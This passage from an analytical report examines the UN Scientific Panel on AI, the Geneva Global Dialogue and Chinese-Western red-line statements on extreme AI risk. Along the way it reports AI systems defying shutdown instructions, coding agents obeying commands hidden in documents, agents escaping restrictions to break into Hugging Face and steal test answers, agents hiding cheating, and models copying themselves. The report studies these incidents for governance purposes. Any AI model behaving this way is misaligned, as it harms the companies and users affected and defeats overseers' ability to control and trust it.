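Tucker and colleagues point out that other scientific bodies go further. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and set up such a committee, with rules on when members must withdraw. They say they have found no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body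 that recommended the panel, so she had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

### Who pays and who staffs the secretariat

The General Assembly created the panel without giving it a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. The panel therefore depends on a few donors. It says in its report that it could not have done its work without the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In June, Bengio asked governments for more money so that the members could meet in person again.

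The resolution says that voluntary contributions should be "made public". The panel's report names its donors, which arguably satisfies this, but it gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. A reader could not tell a donor that paid for one dinner from one that paid for the whole secretariat. Tucker and colleagues recommend a common pool, so that nobody could link a particular government's money to a particular report.

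Spain helped to pay for the panel, helped to lead the negotiations, and hosted the Madrid meeting. These roles gave it more opportunity than most governments to influence the findings, but nothing in the public record suggests that it did so. Its funding is unsurprising, since it had spent a year building the panel.

Governments also tried to limit the UN's own influence. UN agencies compete for donors and for responsibility over AI, and Oweke says some give governments self-serving advice. He adds that member states wanted the secretariat to draw on several agencies rather than be left to the UN's digital office. But the digital office does coordinate the secretariat, under its head, Amandeep Gill, who was a member of the Advisory Body. ITU, UNESCO and other agencies supplied nine rapporteurs for the first report.

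The panel partly separated its writing from this structure. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and they answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. The UN says it does not review or approve the findings. These are sensible precautions, though the digital office still controls the logistics and raises the funds.

### The Byline Times investigation

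In an investigation published on 25 September 2026, the British news site Byline Times reported that the panel has close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*).

Some links of this kind were already public. In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that works on safer forms of AI. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who had led Anthropic's first large funding round and sat on the Advisory Body. Another was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The UN mentions LawZero in its profile of Bengio.

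Money from these sources does not by itself show that the panel was lenient toward either company. Bengio founded LawZero partly because he thinks companies are building AI agents dangerously. A more plausible concern is that donors who worry about extreme risks have supported scientists who share their priorities, and that the panel may therefore give those risks more space. Tucker and colleagues had similarly argued in July, without mentioning donors, that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics.

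The panel's documents cannot settle the matter because they list the four donors to the secretariat but not the funders of members' own laboratories and institutes. The UN's acknowledgement is consistent with the resolution, which requires people to disclose conflicts but does not exclude those who have them. The UN also says that disclosure helps keep the panel's advice impartial, but disclosure to officials does little to reassure the public, and in this case journalists, not the UN, drew attention to the connections.

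### The four tests

Resolution 79/325 requires the panel to have 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality, and to report every year. These requirements are specific enough for anyone to check. The duty to avoid undue influence is much vaguer, because the resolution does not define which conflicts of interest would disqualify a member.

Governments made limited concessions to create the Scientific Panel. Developing countries gave up the plenary of governments they had wanted, and every government gave up the chance to edit the panel's findings. But no government has to act on those findings, pay for the panel or disclose anything about its armed forces.

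The panel has also won only partial acceptance from rival powers. The United States, China and Russia all allowed the resolution to pass in August 2025, but six months later the United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and voted against its members. China and Russia still support the panel.

The resolution clearly passes the test of traceable change, because the panel, its secretariat and its donors' contributions would not exist without it. It is less certain how long they will last. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, the panel's most prominent supporter, is leaving office after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical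 for the UN's work on AI.

The creation of the panel passes three tests, so it barely qualifies as a substantive agreement, unlike the texts of the OECD, UNESCO and the WHO. However, the governments agreed on much less. They decided who should study AI, but not what any of them would do about the results.

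## What the UN Scientific Panel has found and how governments received it

The 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September they added a short brief on loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Governments had created the panel without saying how it should reach agreement or what they would do with its findings.

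### How the members wrote the report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce its report. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Maria Ressa, one of its two co-chairs, said the writing took about a month and a half, according to the UN's transcript of a press briefing. UNESCO's experts wrote their first draft about as quickly, but UNESCO then spent more than a year consulting the public and negotiating with governments. The panel published its report before consulting outside experts more widely.

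The members had full discretion over the content and published it as a "broad consensus", under which no member has to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably "unanimous") agreement. Ressa told journalists the report was "the minimum we all agree on", but the written rule allows the panel to publish a sentence that several members reject, without telling readers which one.

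The report shows signs of haste, as some claims in its executive summary don't match the body. The summary says automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold, but the body reports a more than tenfold increase in data throughput, the rate at which a laboratory produces data. The summary also says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, compared with 1940.

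These errors are small, but many officials will read only the summary, which the UN offers in six languages. The full report is available in English and French. Line-by-line approval like the IPCC's would probably have caught these mismatches.

### What the members agreed

The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. To show how fast the systems are improving, the panel cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

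The members then explain why such scores are becoming less useful for judging safety. Models may have seen the answers during training, and many tests are now so easy that they cannot distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. The members also repeat the warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that models can recognise tests. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Without the independent assessment that makers of medicines and aircraft face, the members write, assurance about AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

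That sentence is unwelcome to any company that defends a release by citing its own test results. The panel that published it included employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

The panel's figure for the pace of AI progress was soon out of date. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. By November, within five months of the report's publication, METR, whose measurements the panel had charted, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If METR's rate holds, the length of tasks these systems can complete will grow about sevenfold between the first report and the next one, which is due in May 2027.

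The panel also agreed on who controls the technology:

| Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models, so they make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company with at least 80 per cent of the world market, such as Nvidia in chip design and the Dutch firm ASML in the most advanced chip-printing machines.

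The panel concludes that a country can gain access to AI and still have no say over it. It describes the "AI divide" as a gap in both access and the capacity to influence how AI develops. Having that influence takes skilled people, computing power and officials who understand the systems. The panel also says that concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. The members who agreed on this wording include two Chinese, two Americans and a Russian.

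AI agents plan and act towards a goal with little human help. The panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" against agents violating their instructions. The evidence includes laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also take over an agent. In one set of tests, attackers hid commands in documents and code that widely used coding agents were reading, and the agents carried out the commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

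Governments often respond to such risks by requiring human supervision. The members found that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. They think people help most with tasks that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or call for ethical judgement. They also say that nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

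The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and companies' voluntary commitments. It found them fragmented, mostly controlled by companies and rarely tested for real-world effects. Some have no means of measurement, while others measure only inputs such as investment and training courses. The members warn that governance could become "symbolic". The criticism also applies to UNESCO's readiness assessments, which provide little evidence of whether a country's laws and institutions protect anyone.

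Some of the findings are encouraging. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. The members also describe an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave hints did 127 per cent better. On a later test of what they had learned, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than expected, and the hints reduced this harm. This part of the report does not support the expectation that buying chatbots for every school will be enough to improve results.

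#### How far the members kept to their mandate

The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy, but some of what its members wrote amounts to recommendations. They write that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that target and amplify it, and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer products. They also call a UN-based platform a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, which favours the organisation that created the panel.

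The report is also not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel members cite its 2026 edition, which Bengio chaired, on developer goodwill, the fragmentation of governance and the evidence dilemma (the choice between acting on weak evidence and acting too late). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a private discussion in July noted that both reports had identified similar risks and the same gaps in measurement. This agreement is weaker evidence for those findings than it would be if the two groups had worked separately.

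### What the members could not conclude

The members list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The table sets out five of them.

| Subject | What studies show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | AI speeds up well-defined writing, coding and consulting tasks | Whether these gains add up across a whole economy |
| Jobs | In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect | The overall effect, and whether new jobs will be good ones |
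| Biological misuse | AI is lowering the expertise needed to make engineered agents | How large the risk is, and what could turn it into a deliberate pandemic |
| Environment | Demand for energy, water and minerals is rising | The full footprint, because developers follow no common reporting standard |
| Governance instruments | Dozens exist | Whether they work |

Forecasts of AI's economic effect vary widely. One estimate is that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while others project that it will make the economy 5 to 7 per cent larger over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. Most of the studies cover formal employment in rich countries, but about two-thirds of the world's workers are elsewhere.

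Governments excluded military AI from the panel's mandate, so its members treat biological and chemical misuse as outside their remit where it concerns the military. They can examine how a model might help a lone extremist, but not how it might help a state's weapons programme.

Some of these admissions of ignorance are substantive. The passage on jobs, for example, contradicts both executives who promise that AI will create more jobs than it destroys and campaigners who say mass unemployment is certain.

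### What the co-chairs added

Ressa and Bengio went further than the agreed text when they presented it to the press. The report says that progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", while Ressa told journalists that it was accelerating. Bengio described a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and said some people in the industry expected this within 18 months to two years. He called himself agnostic about the timing but warned that the world was not ready. The report is more restrained, noting that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress.

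Bengio contradicted the report on one point. He told a reporter at the press conference that economists typically disagree about jobs because they expect AI to advance differently. But the report cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, which found that most of the disagreement remains even when respondents assume the same rate of progress. They differ mainly over how the labour market will absorb AI.

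Journalists pressed the co-chairs on why the panel had made no recommendations. One asked about an international body to examine models before release, and noted that the US government had allowed Anthropic's latest models back into use only the night before. Another said that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without success. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and that scientists could campaign separately, as he and Ressa do. He wanted to separate what is true from what people want, and cited disputes over the IPCC's summaries as a warning.

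The argument is sound, but it depends on the public knowing which role a co-chair is speaking in. Ressa made this clear once, when she told reporters that she was no longer answering as chair. Most listeners will not keep track, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the report with the message "do not wait".

### The brief on loss of control

In its July report, the panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but it first published one on a security incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one directed the individual steps. The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. It could publish this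 quickly because no government had to approve the text, which appeared as an unedited advance version.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel attributes the behaviour partly to training, which rewards a system for reaching a goal. A system may learn to collect the reward without doing the intended task, or to interfere with the process that awards it. This can be worse in more capable systems, which find more loopholes and whose actions are harder to detect.

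The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) identifies the immediate lesson as people's neglect of basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals of their own, break safety instructions and conceal it. The panel concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. On this view, developers cannot infer from containing the problem that their safeguards work.

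The members also point out that such failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. They describe how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems through incident reports, outside scrutiny and several layers of protection, and present these measures as options.

The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but the panel's members say this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. They note that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely.

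Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel chose the wrong subject. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. In their view, the system did what its makers had built it to do, because they gave it a fixed goal and weak rules. They think the panel's attention to the agents' behaviour therefore draws blame away from the company. They also object to the panel's vocabulary. Its members say that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and imply no human-like mind, but elsewhere they write that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of a group.

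The complaint about vocabulary is fair, because readers who are told that agents make sacrifices will forget the disclaimer. The panel could easily have described the outputs plainly.

The argument about blame is weaker. A company can be liable for a product it failed to control, but a court would still need to know why the product behaved as it did and what precautions were reasonable. The panel calls liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but it focuses on the difficulties, including proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues are right that governments can act on corporate negligence without first settling whether AI threatens humanity. If negligence were the only problem, however, better security would solve it, and the panel's main finding is that better security may not be enough.

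### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 30 of the 193 UN members did not attend, though all had the right to. Even so, few meetings on AI have included so many states that neither build advanced models nor belong to the groups that usually discuss them.

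The UN had spent six months gathering views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first (Tanner and colleagues).

The difference is understandable, because most UN members are developing countries, and a government that cannot train engineers or run a data centre has more pressing problems than how a model behaves in a laboratory. But it mattered for the panel, because its central warning was about the subject governments had not put first. Delegates had also had less than a week to read the report.

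The United States, which had voted against the panel's membership in February, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the European Union. He supported a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had also made the panel's independence its priority during the negotiations.

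China showed its priorities most clearly at a conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and plans to host. China presents the organization as a partner that helps countries develop their own AI, which governments had just told the UN they wanted most. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and saw more show than commitment.

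The United States had also been recruiting governments. In late June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a Washington summit on chip and mineral supply chains. The UN's meeting therefore fell between two rival efforts to attract some of the same governments.

Chinese state media said little about the panel's warnings. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) gives the report one sentence, which mentions the 40 experts and the three months but none of their findings.

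#### What the co-chairs' summary commits anyone to

The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, rather than a negotiated text. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that governments had set up the meeting to discuss cooperation and share good practice. They gave it no power to make decisions. The summary records what the co-chairs heard. No state voted on it or signed it, and none has to act on it.

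López and Tammsaar saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital office:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
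- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

Any government could agree with all of this, including that capacity is essential, even if it spends nothing on capacity in other countries. The co-chairs gave no amounts or dates and did not say who should pay.

The list also shows which of the panel's findings governments took up. The remark about building capacity as well as access closely resembles the panel's account of the AI divide, although the phrase may have come from the written submissions. The panel wrote about the capacity to influence how AI develops, which would mean sharing power, while the co-chairs wrote about capacity in general. Safe and trustworthy AI had its own plenary session in Geneva, but none of the four areas mentions AI agents, independent testing or loss of control.

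Some participants in the July discussion thought the panel had at least widened the UN's agenda from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract. Two months later, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

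### Between the first Dialogue and the second

At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, two days after the brief came out, Bengio made proposals that the panel could not make. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called for rapid and accurate incident reporting and for common standards to measure what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways for states to verify compliance.

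A co-chair has asked for shared incident reports, and the company at the centre of the incident has made a similar request. Both requests fit with a warning that no single country sees enough incidents. Reporting may be the panel's best chance of influencing policy, because it would cause companies some embarrassment but would not stop them from releasing products.

The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, for which the General Assembly's president appointed two new co-chairs on 16 October, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to organise the consultations around the panel's findings. That would correct a weakness of the Geneva meeting, for which the UN set the agenda and collected submissions before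 the report existed.

The panel's members serve for three years, but governments have agreed to hold the Dialogue only once more. If they don't renew it, the panel will keep writing reports without a meeting where governments have to hear them.

### The four tests

The panel's report makes its most important claims specific enough to test. Anyone can check its figures for computing power and models, and METR's later measurements exceeded its range for task length. A developer could refute its finding on agents by producing the guarantee it says is missing. The passages on AI's promise for development would be much harder to disprove.

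The report partly meets the test of whether panel members accepted findings that were awkward for their employers or countries. The panel found that safety depends on developers' goodwill, although its members include employees of four large American technology companies. It also found that China and the United States dominate the technology, although it includes experts from both. That goes further than the *International AI Safety Report*, whose company reviewers did not endorse any of its findings. But the panel's members spoke only for themselves, and the rule of broad consensus lets any of them disown a particular sentence.

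The report meets the criterion of acceptance by rivals because experts from China, Russia, the United States and Europe wrote it together on subjects that divide their governments. The governments themselves did not accept any of it, and the US government had opposed the panel's membership.

The panel's findings have not yet led to any change that can be traced to them. The European Commission convened its own scientific panel in October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, but the incidents alone were reason enough to do so. Only five months have passed, and any resulting laws or reporting systems would take longer. The findings pass two and a half of the tests for a substantive agreement, which is just short of enough.

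The co-chairs' summary from Geneva fails all the tests. Its four areas are too broad for a government to contradict and contain no measurable requests. Rival states attended the meeting but did not adopt the text, and no law, budget or institution has resulted from it.

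## Private statements by Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks

Scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) write and sign statements about extreme risks and take them to officials. Diplomats call such unofficial talks between experts from rival countries Track 2 dialogues. Governments wrote the UN panel's mandate and kept military AI out of it, but IDAIS has no mandate, so its participants can write what they like. No government has to respond to their statements.

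### How the dialogues work

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum began as a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI. It runs the series with local partners, which have included the Beijing Academy of AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

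The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing in 2024, the participants spent the first day comparing research plans and possible regulations and agreeing on their statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice that September, policymakers joined on the second day. One of them, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed the statement.

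IDAIS lists 19 signatories for its first statement, 24 for the second, 31 for the third and 32 for the fourth. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. Most of the others are academics, but the Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. No employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta appears on any of the lists.

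### How the statements changed

| Meeting | Main worry | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Terrorists misuse AI, or systems escape human control | Registration of powerful models, independent audits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The same | Five red lines, with market access tied to an international audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | A catastrophe could come at any time | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
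| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems already deceive their makers | Red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists gain the capabilities of states | Legally agreed thresholds for testing models and delaying their release |

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, contains the first statement. The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of models that anyone can download, and wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked for "clear red lines" that AI systems must never cross, without specifying them, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one.

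They did so five months later in Beijing. They also proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their national rules met shared standards. A government that let its companies ignore the red lines would then lose exports.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, concentrates on preparing for emergencies. Its title, a phrase from the first statement, reflects the idea that everyone benefits from research that makes AI safer, whoever pays for it, so rival states can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. The signatories asked developers of the most capable models to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. They added early-warning thresholds that a model would reach before a red line. They also replaced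 the earlier demand for a third of research budgets with "a significant fraction".

The change was probably realistic, because no leading developer had promised a third. OpenAI had come closest in July 2023, before the dialogues began, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and gave examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so this is a participant's reading, but the statement's wording supports it.

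The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. Its signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to set those levels in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and limits on who can use the riskiest models and data.

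This was a shrewd choice of subject, because Washington and Beijing both fear criminals who can shut down a power grid, and they can act against them without first trusting each other's intentions. But the London signatories mentioned loss of control mainly as a later risk. Within weeks, and with no criminal involved, OpenAI's own agents began the break-ins that the UN panel later described in its September brief.

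### The five Beijing red lines

The wording below comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and said they would add to it.

| Red line | Key words | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | A system that can make copies of itself, or build an equal or better system, on its own |
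| Power seeking | "unduly increase its power and influence" | A system that acquires, for example, money, access or computing power beyond what its task requires |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | A system that gives people significant help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | A system that can carry out a damaging attack without a person directing it |
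| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" | A system that hides how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross them before anyone is harmed. This makes them strict, and also lets a laboratory test whether a system crosses them before release. The line on power seeking covers only what a system does.

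#### Which lines an outsider could check

The line on copying is the easiest to test. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a downloadable model from Meta had made a working copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent. One of the researchers, Xudong Pan, later signed the Shanghai statement. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and supplied the tools, so a developer could argue that people had approved and assisted. But the line concerns ability, and a model that can copy itself on request could probably do so without being asked.

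The ban on self-improvement is harder to apply. Developers reportedly already use AI to write most of their new code, including the code used to build the next model. A person still approves the project, but the signatories did not say whether that approval also covers the many code changes that no one reads.

The line on weapons depends on the meaning of "substantially". In London, two years later, the signatories wrote that controlled studies had found "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation" from AI, compared with using the internet alone. This was almost the same word as in Beijing, but they did not say the line had been crossed. They could reasonably argue that writing a laboratory protocol is very different from designing a weapon. But if the people who drew the line do not say when a model has reached it, a company is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

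The case that a red line has been crossed is strongest for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, with nobody directing them, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. It is unclear whether the intrusion meets the "serious financial losses" criterion, since Hugging Face contained it by itself. However, the line forbids the ability to cause such losses, and agents that can break into one company could plausibly do expensive damage at another.

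Evaluators can partly test for deception by comparing how a model behaves when it appears to recognise a test with how it behaves otherwise. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that agents had altered their answers to hide cheating. That is close to what the line forbids, but because the line says "consistently", a developer could argue that the cases were isolated. The line on power seeking is close to useless as written, because nobody has defined "unduly". An agent that rents extra computing power to finish a job on time may or may not have crossed it.

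#### Who would decide

The Beijing signatories said developers should have to show, by experiments or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. National regulators would set the requirements, and an international audit would check the regulators, though no such audit exists.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in this plan, because a developer that does not know what its agents are doing cannot prove much about them. According to Fortune, Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. METR and the UN panel later examined the incident, but neither had the authority to rule that a red line had been crossed or to order a shutdown.

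Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most to make such lines measurable. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and lower warning lines, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models against them. It reported that none had crossed a red line, though some had crossed a warning line. But the laboratory set the lines itself and had an interest in where they were set, because it develops models.

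### What officials said, and whether they listened

The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. It does not name or quote the officials, who may simply have been polite to distinguished visitors.

The meetings around the Shanghai dialogue are better documented. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. He also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI quotes Long as saying that China "attaches great importance" to both AI development and AI safety. The official summaries do not show which dangers they discussed.

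Similar wording later appeared in Chinese policy, but the dates mostly suggest that the scientists did not influence it. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) called for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, or Global AI Governance Initiative, had already used the same four words in the same order. President Xi Jinping announced that initiative on 18 October 2023, the day the scientists first gathered near Oxford, according to the date in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The initiative also mentioned misuse by terrorists.

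Chinese officials were also talking about shutdown before the dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, a Californian institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, collects this and other Chinese statements on shutdown in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The dialogues may have done more to show Western scientists that Chinese officials were already discussing control than to change minds in Beijing.

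The statements are more likely to have influenced institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, which correspond to everything on the Beijing list except power seeking. Researchers from the laboratory signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and it helped host the 2025 meeting. Its director proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing statement but before the Venice signatories asked for early-warning thresholds. But Western companies had been writing safety frameworks with similar categories since 2023, and the laboratory could have borrowed from those.

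People who take part in more than one body also carry ideas between them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the Chinese counterpart of the safety institutes founded by Britain and other countries. Yao, Bengio, Hinton and the policy scholar Xue Lan all took part in its first big public session on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. At that session, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, issued updated voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. Two of the academy's staff had just signed the scientists' statement.

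The commitments are weaker than the statement. They added the prevention of "frontier" risks without defining them, and dropped an earlier reference to AI agents. The number of signatory companies rose from 17 to 22.

Outside the Chinese state, Zhipu AI is the most suggestive case of the dialogues influencing a decision. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. In May, at the AI summit in Seoul, it was the only Chinese firm among the first 16 companies to promise to define risks they would treat as intolerable. The dialogue may have contributed to that promise, but so may the wish to be seen beside Google and OpenAI. Establishing a causal link would require testimony from someone who changed a decision because of the dialogues, and nobody has published any.

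### The comparison with Pugwash

The Beijing signatories began by recalling that scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear war. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* draws the same parallel more explicitly, comparing the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences. It also says Venice produced the "most substantive consensus so far", but this judgement is not independent, because Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the Venice meeting.

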